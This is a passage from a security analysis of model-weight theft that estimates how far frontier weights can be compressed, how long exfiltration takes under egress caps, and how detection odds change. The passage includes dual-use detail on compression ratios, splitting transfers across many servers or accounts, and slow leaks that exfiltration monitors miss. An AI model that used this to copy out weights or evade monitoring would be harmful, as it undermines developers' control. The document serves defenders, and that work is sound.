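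An egress limit strict enough to keep a thief from copying out the 4-bit weights for a year would allow about 127 kilobits per second. At that rate, a single 12 TB checkpoint would take 24 years to transfer. No limit can both delay the theft that long and let checkpoints through at a useful speed, so a tight limit works only at a boundary that checkpoints never cross. The obvious boundary is one that encloses both the training chips and the storage for their checkpoints.

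Developers can save checkpoints often without sending them outside that boundary, by keeping them in the servers' memory and on nearby drives. Peng and colleagues cite eight crashes a day during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips. With hourly checkpoints, each crash would wipe out half an hour of work on average, or four hours a day in total, so developers have a strong incentive to save more often.

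Egress limits conflict with copying checkpoints to another site, for example as a backup or to continue the run there. One solution is to put both sites and the line between them inside the boundary and cap every other connection. The defender then has to protect both sites equally well, because an intruder who enters at the weaker one can copy data from the other over the uncapped line. If copies are rare, staff can carry them on encrypted drives instead, as Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard requires for large transfers.

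A developer who trains one model at several sites has less choice. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites average their changes. *DiLoCo* (2023) reports that also synchronizing Adam's moments tripled the data to send without significantly improving results, so each site kept its own. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) describes the same arrangement.

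Even without the moments, the traffic is heavy. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) reports that each exchange sends as much data as one step of standard data-parallel training, in which the machines share a gradient for every parameter. At 16 bits per number, a trillion-parameter model would need to send 2 TB per exchange, perhaps every hundred steps. That is four times the size of its 4-bit weights. *Prime Collective Communications Library* (2025) describes software for training over the public internet that checks whether all participants have identical parameters and optimizer states, and resends them if necessary. The complete state may therefore travel between sites, and every participant has the weights anyway.

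Reinforcement learning can create the same problem at a single site. Cursor generated its model's attempts at coding tasks on separate machines and frequently sent those machines new weights, sometimes in the middle of an attempt. If a developer places such machines outside the boundary where egress is capped, the weights must cross it repeatedly throughout training.

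## How far weights can be compressed

A thief who leaves the optimizer state behind can also compress the weights before sending them out. The effective size of a model is the smallest amount of data from which a thief could recover a model about as useful as the original. A defender should base an egress limit on the effective size, since it can be far smaller than the file on disk. Storing each weight in 4 bits harms a model so little that the effective size of the trillion-parameter model is almost certainly no more than 0.5 TB. How much lower it is depends on how well models work at 2 bits per weight or fewer. Researchers have tested this mostly on small models, and some published claims go well beyond the tests.

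### Rounding weights to a few levels

Quantization to 4 bits stores each weight as a whole number, commonly from −8 to 7. Multiplying that number by a scale factor shared by a group of weights approximates the original weight. In the group of eight weights below, the one farthest from zero is −0.52, so the software sets the scale to 0.52 / 8 = 0.065, which makes −8 stand for −0.52. It then divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result. The weight 0.10 becomes 1.54, which rounds to 2, and a computer running the model later multiplies 2 by 0.065 to get 0.13. With 2 bits, the whole numbers run only from −2 to 1, and the scale for the same group is 0.52 / 2 = 0.26.

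| Original weight | 4-bit number | Value at 4 bits | 2-bit number | Value at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.130 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.30 | −5 | −0.325 | −1 | −0.26 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.065 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 6 | 0.390 | 1 | 0.26 |
| −0.08 | −1 | −0.065 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 4 | 0.260 | 1 | 0.26 |
| −0.52 | −8 | −0.520 | −2 | −0.52 |
| 0.19 | 3 | 0.195 | 1 | 0.26 |

The eight 4-bit numbers take 32 bits and the scale takes perhaps 16 more, compared with 128 bits for the same weights in BF16. Real formats share each scale among 32 or more weights, so it adds fewer bits per weight.

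Rounding these weights to 4 bits gives a root mean square error of 0.019, about 7 percent of their typical size. The error is 13 percent at 3 bits and 28 percent at 2 bits. Each bit removed halves the number of levels and so roughly doubles the error. This doubling hardly matters between 8 bits and 4, because the error starts at less than half a percent. At 2 bits, the weights 0.42, 0.27 and 0.19 all become 0.26, and three of the small weights become zero.

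Each layer of a model adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs. Random rounding errors partly cancel in these sums, but so do the products themselves, so each sum is off by about the same percentage as the weights. The next layer takes in these errors and adds its own. Errors of a few percent seldom change which token gets the highest score at the end, but errors of at least 25% often do. Quality therefore holds up well down to about 4 bits per weight, then drops quickly.

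Information theory limits how far cleverer rounding can help. If the weights behave like independent random numbers from a bell curve, no method that spends *R* bits on each weight can push the mean squared error below this fraction of the mean squared weight:

$$2^{-2R}$$

Taking the square root gives a typical error of at least 6 percent at 4 bits per weight, 25 percent at 2 bits, 50 percent at 1 bit and 93 percent at 0.1 bits. A better method can get below these figures only if the weights contain patterns. Without reducing the error, a method can also concentrate it where it does little harm.

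Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *GSQ*. They describe an "error wall" at 3 to 4 bits for simple methods, which round each weight separately. Their software tries several permitted values for each weight and searches for the combination that changes a layer's output least on sample text. On Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, their 2-bit versions scored on average more than 4 points higher than those from the best earlier simple method. Their versions with only three levels per weight (1.58 bits) still beat the older methods at 2 bits. More complicated methods that encode several weights together scored 1.3 to 1.7 points higher than *GSQ* at 2 bits, but are hard to apply to very large models.

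### Accuracy of large mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts hold nearly all the weights, so engineers compress them heavily and keep the rest in higher precision. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in FP8, and people compare smaller copies with that file, so there is little left to test at 8 bits.

The 4-bit evidence comes from models of realistic size. In July 2025, Fernanda24, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, posted results for Qwen3-Coder (480 billion parameters) on the 225 programming exercises in the Aider Polyglot test. The 4-bit copy solved two fewer exercises than the 16-bit original, a gap that chance could easily produce. Researchers also run experiments on 4-bit copies. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used public 4-bit copies of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (1 trillion)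 because chip memory was limited. The Kimi K2 copy uses 4 bits only for the main experts.

Most of the careful comparisons below 4 bits use smaller models. The table combines Mixtral 8x7B scores from *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) with DeepSeek-V2-Lite scores from *GEMQ* (2026). Each score is an average over seven or eight tests, and the bits are averages per expert weight.

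| Model | 16-bit weights | 16 bits | 3 bits | 2.5 bits | 2 bits | 1.75 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97 GB | 72.7 | 70.9 | 68.4 | 62.6 | 59.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31 GB | 64.2 | not given | 60.7 | 53.8 | not given |

The loss varies widely between tests, which the averages don't show. At 2 bits, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects where guessing scores about 25, fell from 54.9 to 28.6. Its score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell only from 80.1 to 76.6. A 2-bit copy of this model would still produce sensible sentences but have lost most of its knowledge.

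All the results in both rows except the 3-bit one use mixed precision, which gives more bits to the experts that matter most. With 2 bits for every expert, Mixtral scored 58.7, slightly below its score with mixed precision at 1.75 bits. *MC#* (2025) reports a similar benefit for a model that handles images as well as text. At an average of 2.57 bits, that model scored 2.1 percent below its 16-bit score, while giving every expert 3 bits lowered various models' scores by 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

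Researchers have improved mixed precision quickly. *Q-Strata* (2026) reports a perplexity of 12.1 for Mixtral at 1.75 bits, compared with 25.2 for an earlier method. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely ones. In *BitsMoE* (2026), an 80-billion-parameter model averaged 64.1 percent on a set of tests at 1.4 bits, 13 points more than the same earlier method at 2 bits. A defender who relied on 2024 results would now overestimate the effective size.

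Most low-bit results for models with hundreds of billions of parameters come from the people who publish the compressed copies. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed copies of most popular open models, reported in September 2025 that a 3-bit copy of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, solved 75.6 percent of the Aider Polyglot exercises. Unsloth's labels understate the average number of bits per parameter because they refer to the most heavily compressed parts of a file. For example, Unsloth says its "1-bit" copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 takes 192 GB, or 2.3 bits per parameter.

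Unsloth also published results for a "1-bit" copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in November 2026. The copy scored 69.5 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, and 65.8 percent on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. According to Unsloth, the previous version at full quality scored 82.7 percent on Terminal-Bench and 54.4 percent on DeepSWE. The lower Terminal-Bench score may reflect a substantial loss from compression, but the comparison cannot isolate that effect because the model version also changed.

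Unsloth has also warned against using its 1-bit copies for tasks in which a model operates software. For a model with 27 billion parameters, it compared the first 32 tokens of each compressed copy's answers with the original's. Agreement dropped from around 25 percent to under 10 percent between two neighbouring file sizes at about 2 bits. Below that point the model repeated itself, gave empty answers and failed to call tools. The model still chose the same next token as the original about 77 percent of the time, so a copy can match the original on most single tokens even when it no longer works.

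There are hints that trillion-parameter models lose less quality at low precision than smaller models do. Dadgarnia and colleagues applied their method to Kimi K2.5 and call the result "close-to-lossless". They also credit an older method, QMoE, with the first compression of a trillion-parameter model to less than 1 bit per parameter. Defenders need to know how much ability such a copy keeps, and tests on small models cannot settle that.

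### Models that developers release in 4 bits

Compression ratios are usually measured against 16-bit weights, but a thief has much less to gain from compressing a model that its developer already trained to work in 4 bits. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, and DeepSeek released the experts, which contain 96 percent of them, at 4.25 bits per parameter. The official weights take up 162 GB, compared with 568 GB at 16 bits.

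AtomicChat's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF* documents a series of smaller copies of this model. The publisher measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and how often each copy picked the same next token as the official weights:

| File size | Bits per expert weight | Perplexity | Same next token as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162.1 GB (original weights) | 4.25 | 4.53 | 100% |
| 154.5 GB | 4.25 | 4.54 | 87.4% |
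| 118.2 GB | 3.20 | 4.67 | 85.4% |
| 104.0 GB | 2.79 | 4.88 | 83.6% |
| 85.1 GB | 2.25 | 5.49 | 79.2% |
| 70.2 GB | 1.81 | 6.38 | 74.5% |

The 154.5 GB copy leaves the experts unchanged and stores only the other 4 percent of the weights more coarsely. This changed the next token in one case out of eight, but perplexity barely moved, so most of the changed tokens were probably about as good as the originals. Below 3 bits, perplexity rises too, and at 1.81 bits it is 41 percent higher. The publisher describes the next larger file, at 1.89 bits, as the smallest that stays coherent. None of these figures measures ability on real tasks.

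The smallest file is smaller than the weights DeepSeek published by a factor of 2.3, although a comparison with 16-bit weights would suggest an eightfold reduction. AtomicChat argues that a model trained for 4 bits has no spare precision, so its errors below 3 bits grow faster than those of a model trained for 16 bits. That is plausible, but the measurements include no 16-bit model for comparison. The size reduction for Kimi K3 is similar. Its official files take 1.56 TB, and Unsloth describes a "1-bit" copy that is 62 percent smaller, or about 0.6 TB. The copy's next token matches the original's 78.9 percent of the time.

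File names can also overstate the number of bits per parameter. Unsloth labels its lossless copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash as 8-bit, but it takes 162 GB, only 7 GB more than the 4-bit copy. Dividing a copy's total bytes by the model's parameter count gives the actual average bytes per parameter.

### Compression that relies on later repair

All the copies above have to run directly from the compressed file. A thief's copy doesn't need to, because the thief has time after the theft to rebuild the model and train it further to recover lost performance. Davis Brown, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika tested this idea in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026).

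Their method cuts each layer's weights into small groups and builds a table of typical groups. For each group, the file then needs only a short reference to the closest table entry, plus some corrections. The model rebuilt from the table is damaged, so the researchers repaired it by training it on public text. For models that follow instructions, they added fine-tuning on example conversations.

They tried the method on two of Alibaba's Qwen2 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model got 1 billion tokens of repair training, about 0.01 percent of the text used for its original training, and the larger one got only 50 million. They compared the method with AQLM, a strong existing method whose output has to stay small enough to run efficiently. They measured loss on ordinary web text.

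| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU, new method | MMLU, AQLM | Loss, new method | Loss, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | | 3.28 | |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 3.33 | 3.65 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 | 3.69 | 6.39 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 | 4.27 | 8.49 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | | 2.55 | |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 2.81 | 2.74 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 | 3.16 | 3.28 |
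| | about 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 | 3.22 | 3.37 |

(The paper labels the smallest files "low compression" and the largest "high compression", so a quick look at its results gives the wrong impression.)

At 1.15 bits, AQLM's copy of the small model does no better than guessing on MMLU, while the repaired copy scores within 2 points of the original. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6, so the recovered ability must have come from the compressed file.

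The results for the 7-billion-parameter model are less favorable to a thief. The new method performs about as well as AQLM at 3.01 and 2.26 bits and clearly better only at 1.5 bits, where the repaired model lost 22 points. At 2.26 bits it lost 9 points, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 1 point with even fewer bits. The most likely reason is that the 7-billion-parameter model's repair budget was almost a hundred times smaller per parameter. The results cannot confirm this because the model and the budget changed together.

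### How well the headline ratios hold up

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* claims in its abstract that weights can be compressed 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". The figure of 16 comes from the 1.15-bit copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is a compression of 13.9 times. The copy's MMLU score fell by only 1.6 points, but its loss rose by 0.41, which means that it gave the correct next token a probability about a third lower on average. MMLU questions are multiple choice with four options, so the score can miss damage that matters when a model writes a long program or argument.

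The smallest copy tested for capability has 0.58 bits per parameter, making it about 28 times smaller than the original. It scored 8 points lower on MMLU, keeping roughly three quarters of the original's margin over the random-weight model. A hundredfold reduction would mean 0.16 bits per parameter, and the paper reports no MMLU score near that level.

The largest suggested reduction is 160-fold, which would take Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues present this as a possibility, based only on weight error. They compressed the weights to different sizes and found that the mean squared error stayed very low even at 0.1 bits. Citing limited resources, they did not rebuild the model or test what it could do.

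There is good reason to doubt that 0.1 bits per weight is enough for a faithful copy. For weights without patterns, compressing that far would leave an error of at least 87 percent of the mean squared weight, so a faithful copy would require the weights to be extraordinarily repetitive. A small mean squared error can also be misleading, because it depends on how large the weights are. Wider models tend to have smaller weights, so an absolute error that looks tiny may still be large relative to the weights.

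There is some evidence that larger models compress better. In the Pythia family of models, the weight error at a given number of bits fell gradually as model size grew, though this too concerns only weight error. The largest model that the researchers compressed and then tested had 7 billion parameters, about 140 times fewer than the running example. But their estimate of how long a theft would take assumes a 32-fold reduction, to 0.5 bits per parameter, of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters.

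Repair would also take more training at that scale. If a trillion-parameter model needs as many tokens per parameter as the small model did, its repair would take about 670 billion tokens. That is under a tenth of the 7 trillion tokens originally used to train Qwen2, so the repair would cost far less than training a model from scratch and would not deter a well-funded thief. A large model might need fewer tokens per parameter, but nobody has published a test.

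The experiments show that 2 bits per weight is not the lower limit for compression. Training after compression can make an otherwise useless copy of a small model usable, and defenders have no good reason to assume that this would fail on a large one.

### Making weights harder to compress

Brown and colleagues also tried to make the weights harder to compress. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens with a penalty on correlations between the rows of each weight matrix, because compression exploits those correlations. This raised the compressed size by only 3 to 10 percent for the same weight error, and the results were noisy. A 0.14 TB file would grow to 0.16 TB at most.

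The researchers' moving-target defence regularly switches the server to different but mathematically equivalent weights so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. However, they found that a thief could largely undo the switch with standard matrix calculations. Their watermark, a hidden code in one layer that records when and where a copy was made, remained readable after fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, but they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it.

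The watermark could help trace a stolen model, but it does not make the file larger. Of the three defences, only the penalty changes the effective size, and its effect is much smaller than the difference between one compression method and the next.

### Leaving out experts, distilling and packing

A thief might also take only part of the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one. This is surely right for an arbitrary part, because the model would keep sending tokens to missing experts. It may not hold for a carefully chosen part, and the best evidence on this comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, which wanted a model that would fit on a personal computer.

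*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how NVIDIA cut a mixture-of-experts model from 120 to 74 billion parameters. Its engineers ranked the experts in each layer by importance on 8 million tokens of sample text, dropped the least important and made the rest narrower. They then repaired the model by distillation, training it to reproduce the original's next-token probabilities. The repaired model's average score on nine tests was 4.9 percent lower than the original's. After training it further, they stored its experts at about 2 bits per weight and distilled it again, with the 16-bit version as the teacher.

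| | Original, 120 billion parameters, 16 bits | Cut to 74 billion, 16 bits | Cut to 74 billion, experts at about 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 240 GB (calculated) | 148 GB | 22.1 GB |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.8 | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 71.5 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 61.9 | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work) | 34.5 | 31.1 | 28.5 |
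| AA-Omniscience (recall of facts) | 26.0 | 21.8 | 16.9 |

The final file is about 11 times smaller than the original, or 1.5 bits for each of the original 120 billion parameters. The model kept most of its skill at science questions and web research, but its score for recalling facts fell by more than a third. NVIDIA's engineers also found that a large model stored at 2 bits outperforms a smaller one stored at higher precision in the same amount of memory, so a thief who can move only a fixed amount of data would do better to round the weights to very few bits than to drop many experts.

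NVIDIA used far more computing power than ordinary rounding needs. The first round of distillation took 128 chips for about 64 hours and needed the teacher model throughout. An intruder who wanted the same result before copying anything would have to run the distillation on the developer's own chips, and the developer might notice more than 8,000 chip-hours of unexplained work. Brown and colleagues' method needs much less work before the theft because the repair comes afterwards, but their time estimate leaves out the compression that has to run on the developer's servers.

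Distillation can also produce a much smaller model, which would proportionally reduce the data a thief has to copy. NVIDIA's results combine distillation with the removal of experts, so they do not show how much ability a model would keep if reduced to, for example, a tenth of its parameters. A competitor can distill a model from its published answers without access to the weights, but Brown and colleagues note that such copies typically perform much worse than the original.

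Lossless compression, as in a zip program, can shrink 16-bit weights somewhat. In the BF16 format, the sign bit and seven mantissa bits are close to random, but the exponents repeat often because most weights in a layer have similar sizes. For weights that follow a bell curve, the exponent holds only about 2.5 bits of information, so a good program could store each weight in about 10.5 bits and reduce 2 TB to about 1.3 TB. These figures are calculated, not measured on a real model. Lossless compression matters little in practice because rounding weights to 4 bits saves much more, and by the same calculation it could shrink a 4-bit file by at most about a tenth.

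### The effective size of a trillion-parameter model

The sizes below come from applying each of these results to the running example. They assume that compression ratios measured on other models hold for one with 1 trillion parameters and 16-bit weights.

| What the thief copies | Bits per original parameter | Size | Evidence that the copy stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 weights with lossless compression | about 10.5 | 1.3 TB | Certain to be identical, but the size is only calculated |
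| 4-bit weights | 4 | 0.5 TB | Nearly equal scores for a 480-billion-parameter model |
| "1-bit" copy of the kind Unsloth makes | 2.3 | 0.29 TB | The publisher's own tests on models with hundreds of billions of parameters |
| Fewer experts, 2-bit storage and distillation | 1.5 | 0.18 TB | NVIDIA's tests on a 120-billion-parameter model, with clear losses |
| Table compression and repair | 1.15 | 0.14 TB | One model with 1.5 billion parameters |
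| Table compression and repair | 0.58 | 0.07 TB | The same small model, with clear losses |
| Table compression, Llama-3-70B ratio | 0.1 | 0.0125 TB | Weight error only |

How much quality a thief would give up for a smaller file depends on what the thief wants the model for. A group that wants help with one dangerous task might settle for a copy that has lost many facts. A company that wants to compete with the developer would notice a loss of several points on every test and might prefer to wait longer for the larger 4-bit file.

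A defender planning for a capable thief should probably assume this model can be compressed to 0.15 TB. That is smaller than anything demonstrated at a comparable scale, but compression methods improved markedly within 2026, and the weights may still be worth stealing years after the defender sets the limit. The 0.15 TB figure is even more cautious for a model trained to run in 4 bits. Planning for 0.0125 TB would mean relying on a compression result that nobody has shown to produce a working model.

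The outbound rate limit needed depends heavily on the checkpoint size assumed. At a rate that would take a year to transfer 2 TB of BF16 weights, a 0.15 TB compressed copy would take less than four weeks.

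## How long a theft takes under a rate limit

Once a thief has shrunk a model to its effective size, the time needed to send it out depends on how fast the defender lets data leave and how much of that traffic the thief can use:

$$T = \frac{S}{R \times u}$$

*T* is the exfiltration time, *S* the effective size and *R* the outbound rate the defender allows. The usable fraction *u* is the share of that rate, from 0 to 1, that the thief can fill with stolen data. If *S* is in bits and *R* in bits per second, *T* is in seconds. For example, the 2 TB of BF16 weights are 16 trillion bits, which take 16 million seconds, or 185 days, to send over a 1 Mbit/s line that the thief has entirely to themselves.

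### The permitted rate and the usable fraction

*R* is the total rate over every connection the thief can use at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an intruder who compromises 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server were capped at 1 Mbit/s, one server would need 46 days to send the 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model, but 10,000 servers together would need less than seven minutes. A cap on each machine is therefore a weak defence unless the whole site is capped too.

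Nobody has published a measurement of *u* from a real theft, so every value is an assumption. At *u* = 1, the thief uses all the allowed bandwidth and customers get nothing. One commenter on the LessWrong post *text compression can help secure model weights* estimated that OpenAI's daily text output and a frontier model are both about 1 TB, which would let a thief take the weights in about a day. Another objected that someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours.

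The same discussion brings up spare capacity. Demand varies during the day, so a defender who doesn't want to turn customers away has to set the cap above average traffic. If the cap is twice the average, half the capacity is idle on average, and *u* could reach 0.5 without delaying any answers. The defender can lower *u* by setting the cap closer to real demand and accepting slow answers at busy times.

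### Times for the trillion-parameter model

The times below assume *u* = 1, so they are the shortest possible. At *u* = 0.1 each would be ten times as long.

| What the thief copies | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s | 400 KB per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint, 12 TB | 27 hours | 11 days | 3 years | 3,400 years |
| BF16 weights, 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days | 185 days | 570 years |
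| 4-bit copy, 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 46 days | 143 years |
| 1-bit copy, 0.125 TB | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 36 years |

A rate of 1 Gbit/s, which many homes now have, offers no protection. The rate of 400 KB per hour is an extreme case for illustration. It is about 0.9 kilobits per second, or the text of one novel every hour. At that speed, even the 0.0125 TB copy, which nobody has shown to work, would take more than three and a half years to transfer.

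Stealing a 1-bit copy instead of the full checkpoint shortens the theft 96-fold, while the rates in the table differ by a factor of more than a million. A low enough cap can therefore more than offset the thief's gains from compression, provided the systems behind it can do their work at that speed.

### Brown and colleagues' model of a public service

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* applies the same arithmetic to a service with about 100 million daily users. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief already controls the servers and can get data out only in answers to accounts that the thief also controls. Their formula is

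$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

*M* is the uncompressed size in bits, and *c* is the fraction left after compression, so a 32-fold reduction means *c* = 1/32. *E* is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the fraction of the bits sent to those accounts that carry stolen data. The numerator is the effective size. The denominator equals *R* × *u* in bits per day, so *T* is in days.

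This estimate uses values chosen to resemble GPT-4. The model has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, which makes 3.6 TB, or 28.8 trillion bits. In the text-only case, each user receives ten pages of 500 words a day, about 240,000 bits. The thief has 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of what they receive. The thief therefore collects 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, or 0.6 GB, and needs 6,000 days to collect the whole file. The service sends about 3 TB a day to all its users, so the thief can use only about 0.02 percent of its total output.

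The other cases add an image of 1.5 MB per user per day, then half an hour of audio, then half an hour of high-definition video. Working through the formula for each case gives:

| What each user receives | Uncompressed weights | After 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

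According to the paper's abstract, compression cuts the time for a theft from months to days, but this applies to the service with images. For a text service, compression cuts the time from 16 years to about six months, which still leaves a defender a good deal of time.

Output per user affects the theft time more than any other input, because video takes about 38,500 times as many bits as text. To avoid much of this effect, Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on servers that send out only text and producing images and audio on other machines. A cap on traffic between the two groups then brings the calculation back to the first row of the table. This works only if the other machines don't hold the language model's weights, and it would not help with a model that generates images or speech itself.

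### The chance of catching the thief

A slow theft gives the defender more days on which to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has the same chance *p* of detecting the thief every day, and that detection at any point before the last byte defeats the theft. The thief's chance of success is then

$$P = (1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}$$

If *p* is 0.1 percent, a thief in the text-only case would get away with the uncompressed weights about 0.25 percent of the time and with the compressed ones 83 percent of the time. In the case with images, compression raises the chance of success from 89 percent to 99.6 percent, so at this level of detection the thief would probably succeed even without it.

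The approximation on the right is accurate for small *p* and depends only on the product of *p* and *T*. Doubling the daily chance of detection therefore helps a defender as much as halving the permitted rate.

If the daily chance of detection is 0.1 percent, half of all thieves would still be undetected after 693 days, much longer than in ordinary break-ins. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, reports that intruders in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. If the daily chance of detection were constant, that median would correspond to about 4.8 percent a day.

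Ordinary break-ins are a poor guide to a state agency stealing a model, though. Some of Mandiant's cases involve criminals who want a quick payoff, and extortionists reveal the break-in when they make contact to get paid. Endigest, a site that publishes automatic summaries of company blogs, gives an average of 122 days for the report's cases of espionage and of North Korean workers who take IT jobs at foreign companies. Stealing a whole model in that time would mean copying about 0.8 percent of it a day. Both durations also leave out intruders who haven't been found yet.

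The thief's chance of success changes enormously between these values:

| Theft in Brown and colleagues' model | 0.1% a day (their assumption) | 0.8% a day (122-day average) | 4.8% a day (14-day median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, uncompressed, 6,000 days | 0.25% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Text, compressed, 188 days | 83% | 21% | 0.01% |
| Images, uncompressed, 118 days | 89% | 38% | 0.3% |
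| Images, compressed, 3.7 days | 99.6% | 97% | 83% |

A theft that takes less than four days probably succeeds even against a defender who catches intruders at the ordinary rate. The outcome of a theft that takes several months depends almost entirely on *p*, the input with the least evidence behind it.

The first problem with treating *p* as constant is that thieves differ in skill. Mandiant attributes the longer median to a subset of intruders who stay hidden for long periods, often in devices at the edge of the network that lack standard monitoring. Suppose half of all thieves face a 5 percent chance of detection each day and the other half 0.1 percent. Over 188 days, nearly all of the first half would fail and 83 percent of the second half would succeed, for an overall success rate of about 41 percent. Applying the average daily chance of 2.55 percent to everyone would give a success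 rate below 1 percent. An average from past incidents can therefore make a defender far too confident, because the thieves most likely to try for a frontier model are also the most skilled.

The other problem is that *p* probably depends on how fast the thief sends data, which Brown and colleagues list among the limitations of their model. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a monitor on simulated leaks in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. The monitor generally caught faster leaks sooner and missed some of the slowest.

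It makes a difference how steeply the risk rises with speed. Suppose the daily chance of detection is proportional to the amount sent per day, *r*, so that *p* = *kr* for some constant *k*. The theft takes *S*/*r* days, and the product becomes

$$pT = kr \times \frac{S}{r} = kS$$

If the risk rises in proportion to the transfer speed, speed doesn't change the thief's overall odds, and only a smaller file improves them. With a constant *p*, the fastest theft is the safest for the thief, and a rate cap rules it out. If the risk rises faster than the speed does, for example because an alarm goes off above a certain volume, a slow theft is safest. The thief may then already be sending less than the cap allows, in which case the cap doesn't make the theft take longer.

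Real intruders probably face two kinds of detection risk. An unusual login or an unfamiliar program can expose them on any day, however little they send, and large transfers add to the risk.

### Accounts, words and compression

Brown and colleagues give the 200,000 accounts and the one-tenth share as upper limits, so their times are the shortest in the range they consider. The 200,000 accounts are 0.2 percent of the assumed users, which they think is the most one attacker could run before the activity became easy to detect, but they don't test this. Each account would receive only 3 KB of stolen data a day, so the thief would have to keep a very large number of accounts active for months. With 20,000 accounts, the compressed text-only theft would take 1,875 days and succeed 15 percent of the time. With 2,000 accounts, it would take 51 years. Limits on who can open an account might therefore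 delay the theft as much as a lower cap would.

The text volume also looks high for the period. Ten pages a day for each of 100 million users comes to 500 billion words a day, but in the February 2024 statement that Brown and colleagues cite, OpenAI's Sam Altman gave a figure of about 100 billion. With a fifth as much text per user, the compressed theft would take 938 days and succeed 39 percent of the time. However, a thief's accounts could request more text than the average user does, and services have grown since 2024.

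Brown and colleagues themselves call the 32-fold compression extreme, and the small model they tested at nearly that level lost 8 points on MMLU. An earlier workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed compression of up to 16-fold. The text-only case at different ratios, with the original 0.1 percent chance of detection, looks like this:

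| Compression | Bits per parameter | Size | Time | Thief's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 3.6 TB | 6,000 days | 0.25% |
| 4-fold | 4 | 0.9 TB | 1,500 days | 22% |
| 8-fold | 2 | 0.45 TB | 750 days | 47% |
| 16-fold | 1 | 0.23 TB | 375 days | 69% |
| 32-fold | 0.5 | 0.11 TB | 188 days | 83% |

Ordinary 4-bit rounding, which is well supported for very large models, already raises the thief's chance from one in 400 to more than one in five. The disputed part of the compression range, from 4-fold to 32-fold, changes the theft time by a factor of eight. That is less than the effect of adding images to the service, which changes the time by a factor of 51, or of cutting the accounts from 200,000 to 2,000.

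### What the defender gains from delay

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts by how long they take. A very fast theft is over before anyone can intervene. One that takes days or weeks gives an incident-response team a chance to notice and stop it. If a theft takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it.

A rate limit keeps a thief from finishing within minutes or hours, and monitoring then forces the thief to choose between sending data fast enough to risk discovery and slowly enough to stay hidden. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, for one model they tested, their monitoring would limit a thief to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. For a 1 TB model and a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day, this would extend the theft from about one day to more than 200. (They write "1000Gb", but the result only fits if the unit is gigabytes.)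 In the formula, *u* falls from 1 to 0.005.

Detection helps only if the defender can act on it before the transfer ends. If it takes a day to confirm an alarm and disconnect the servers, a thief who needs 3.7 days to copy the weights has to stay hidden for only the first 2.7. For a 188-day theft, the same delay hardly matters.
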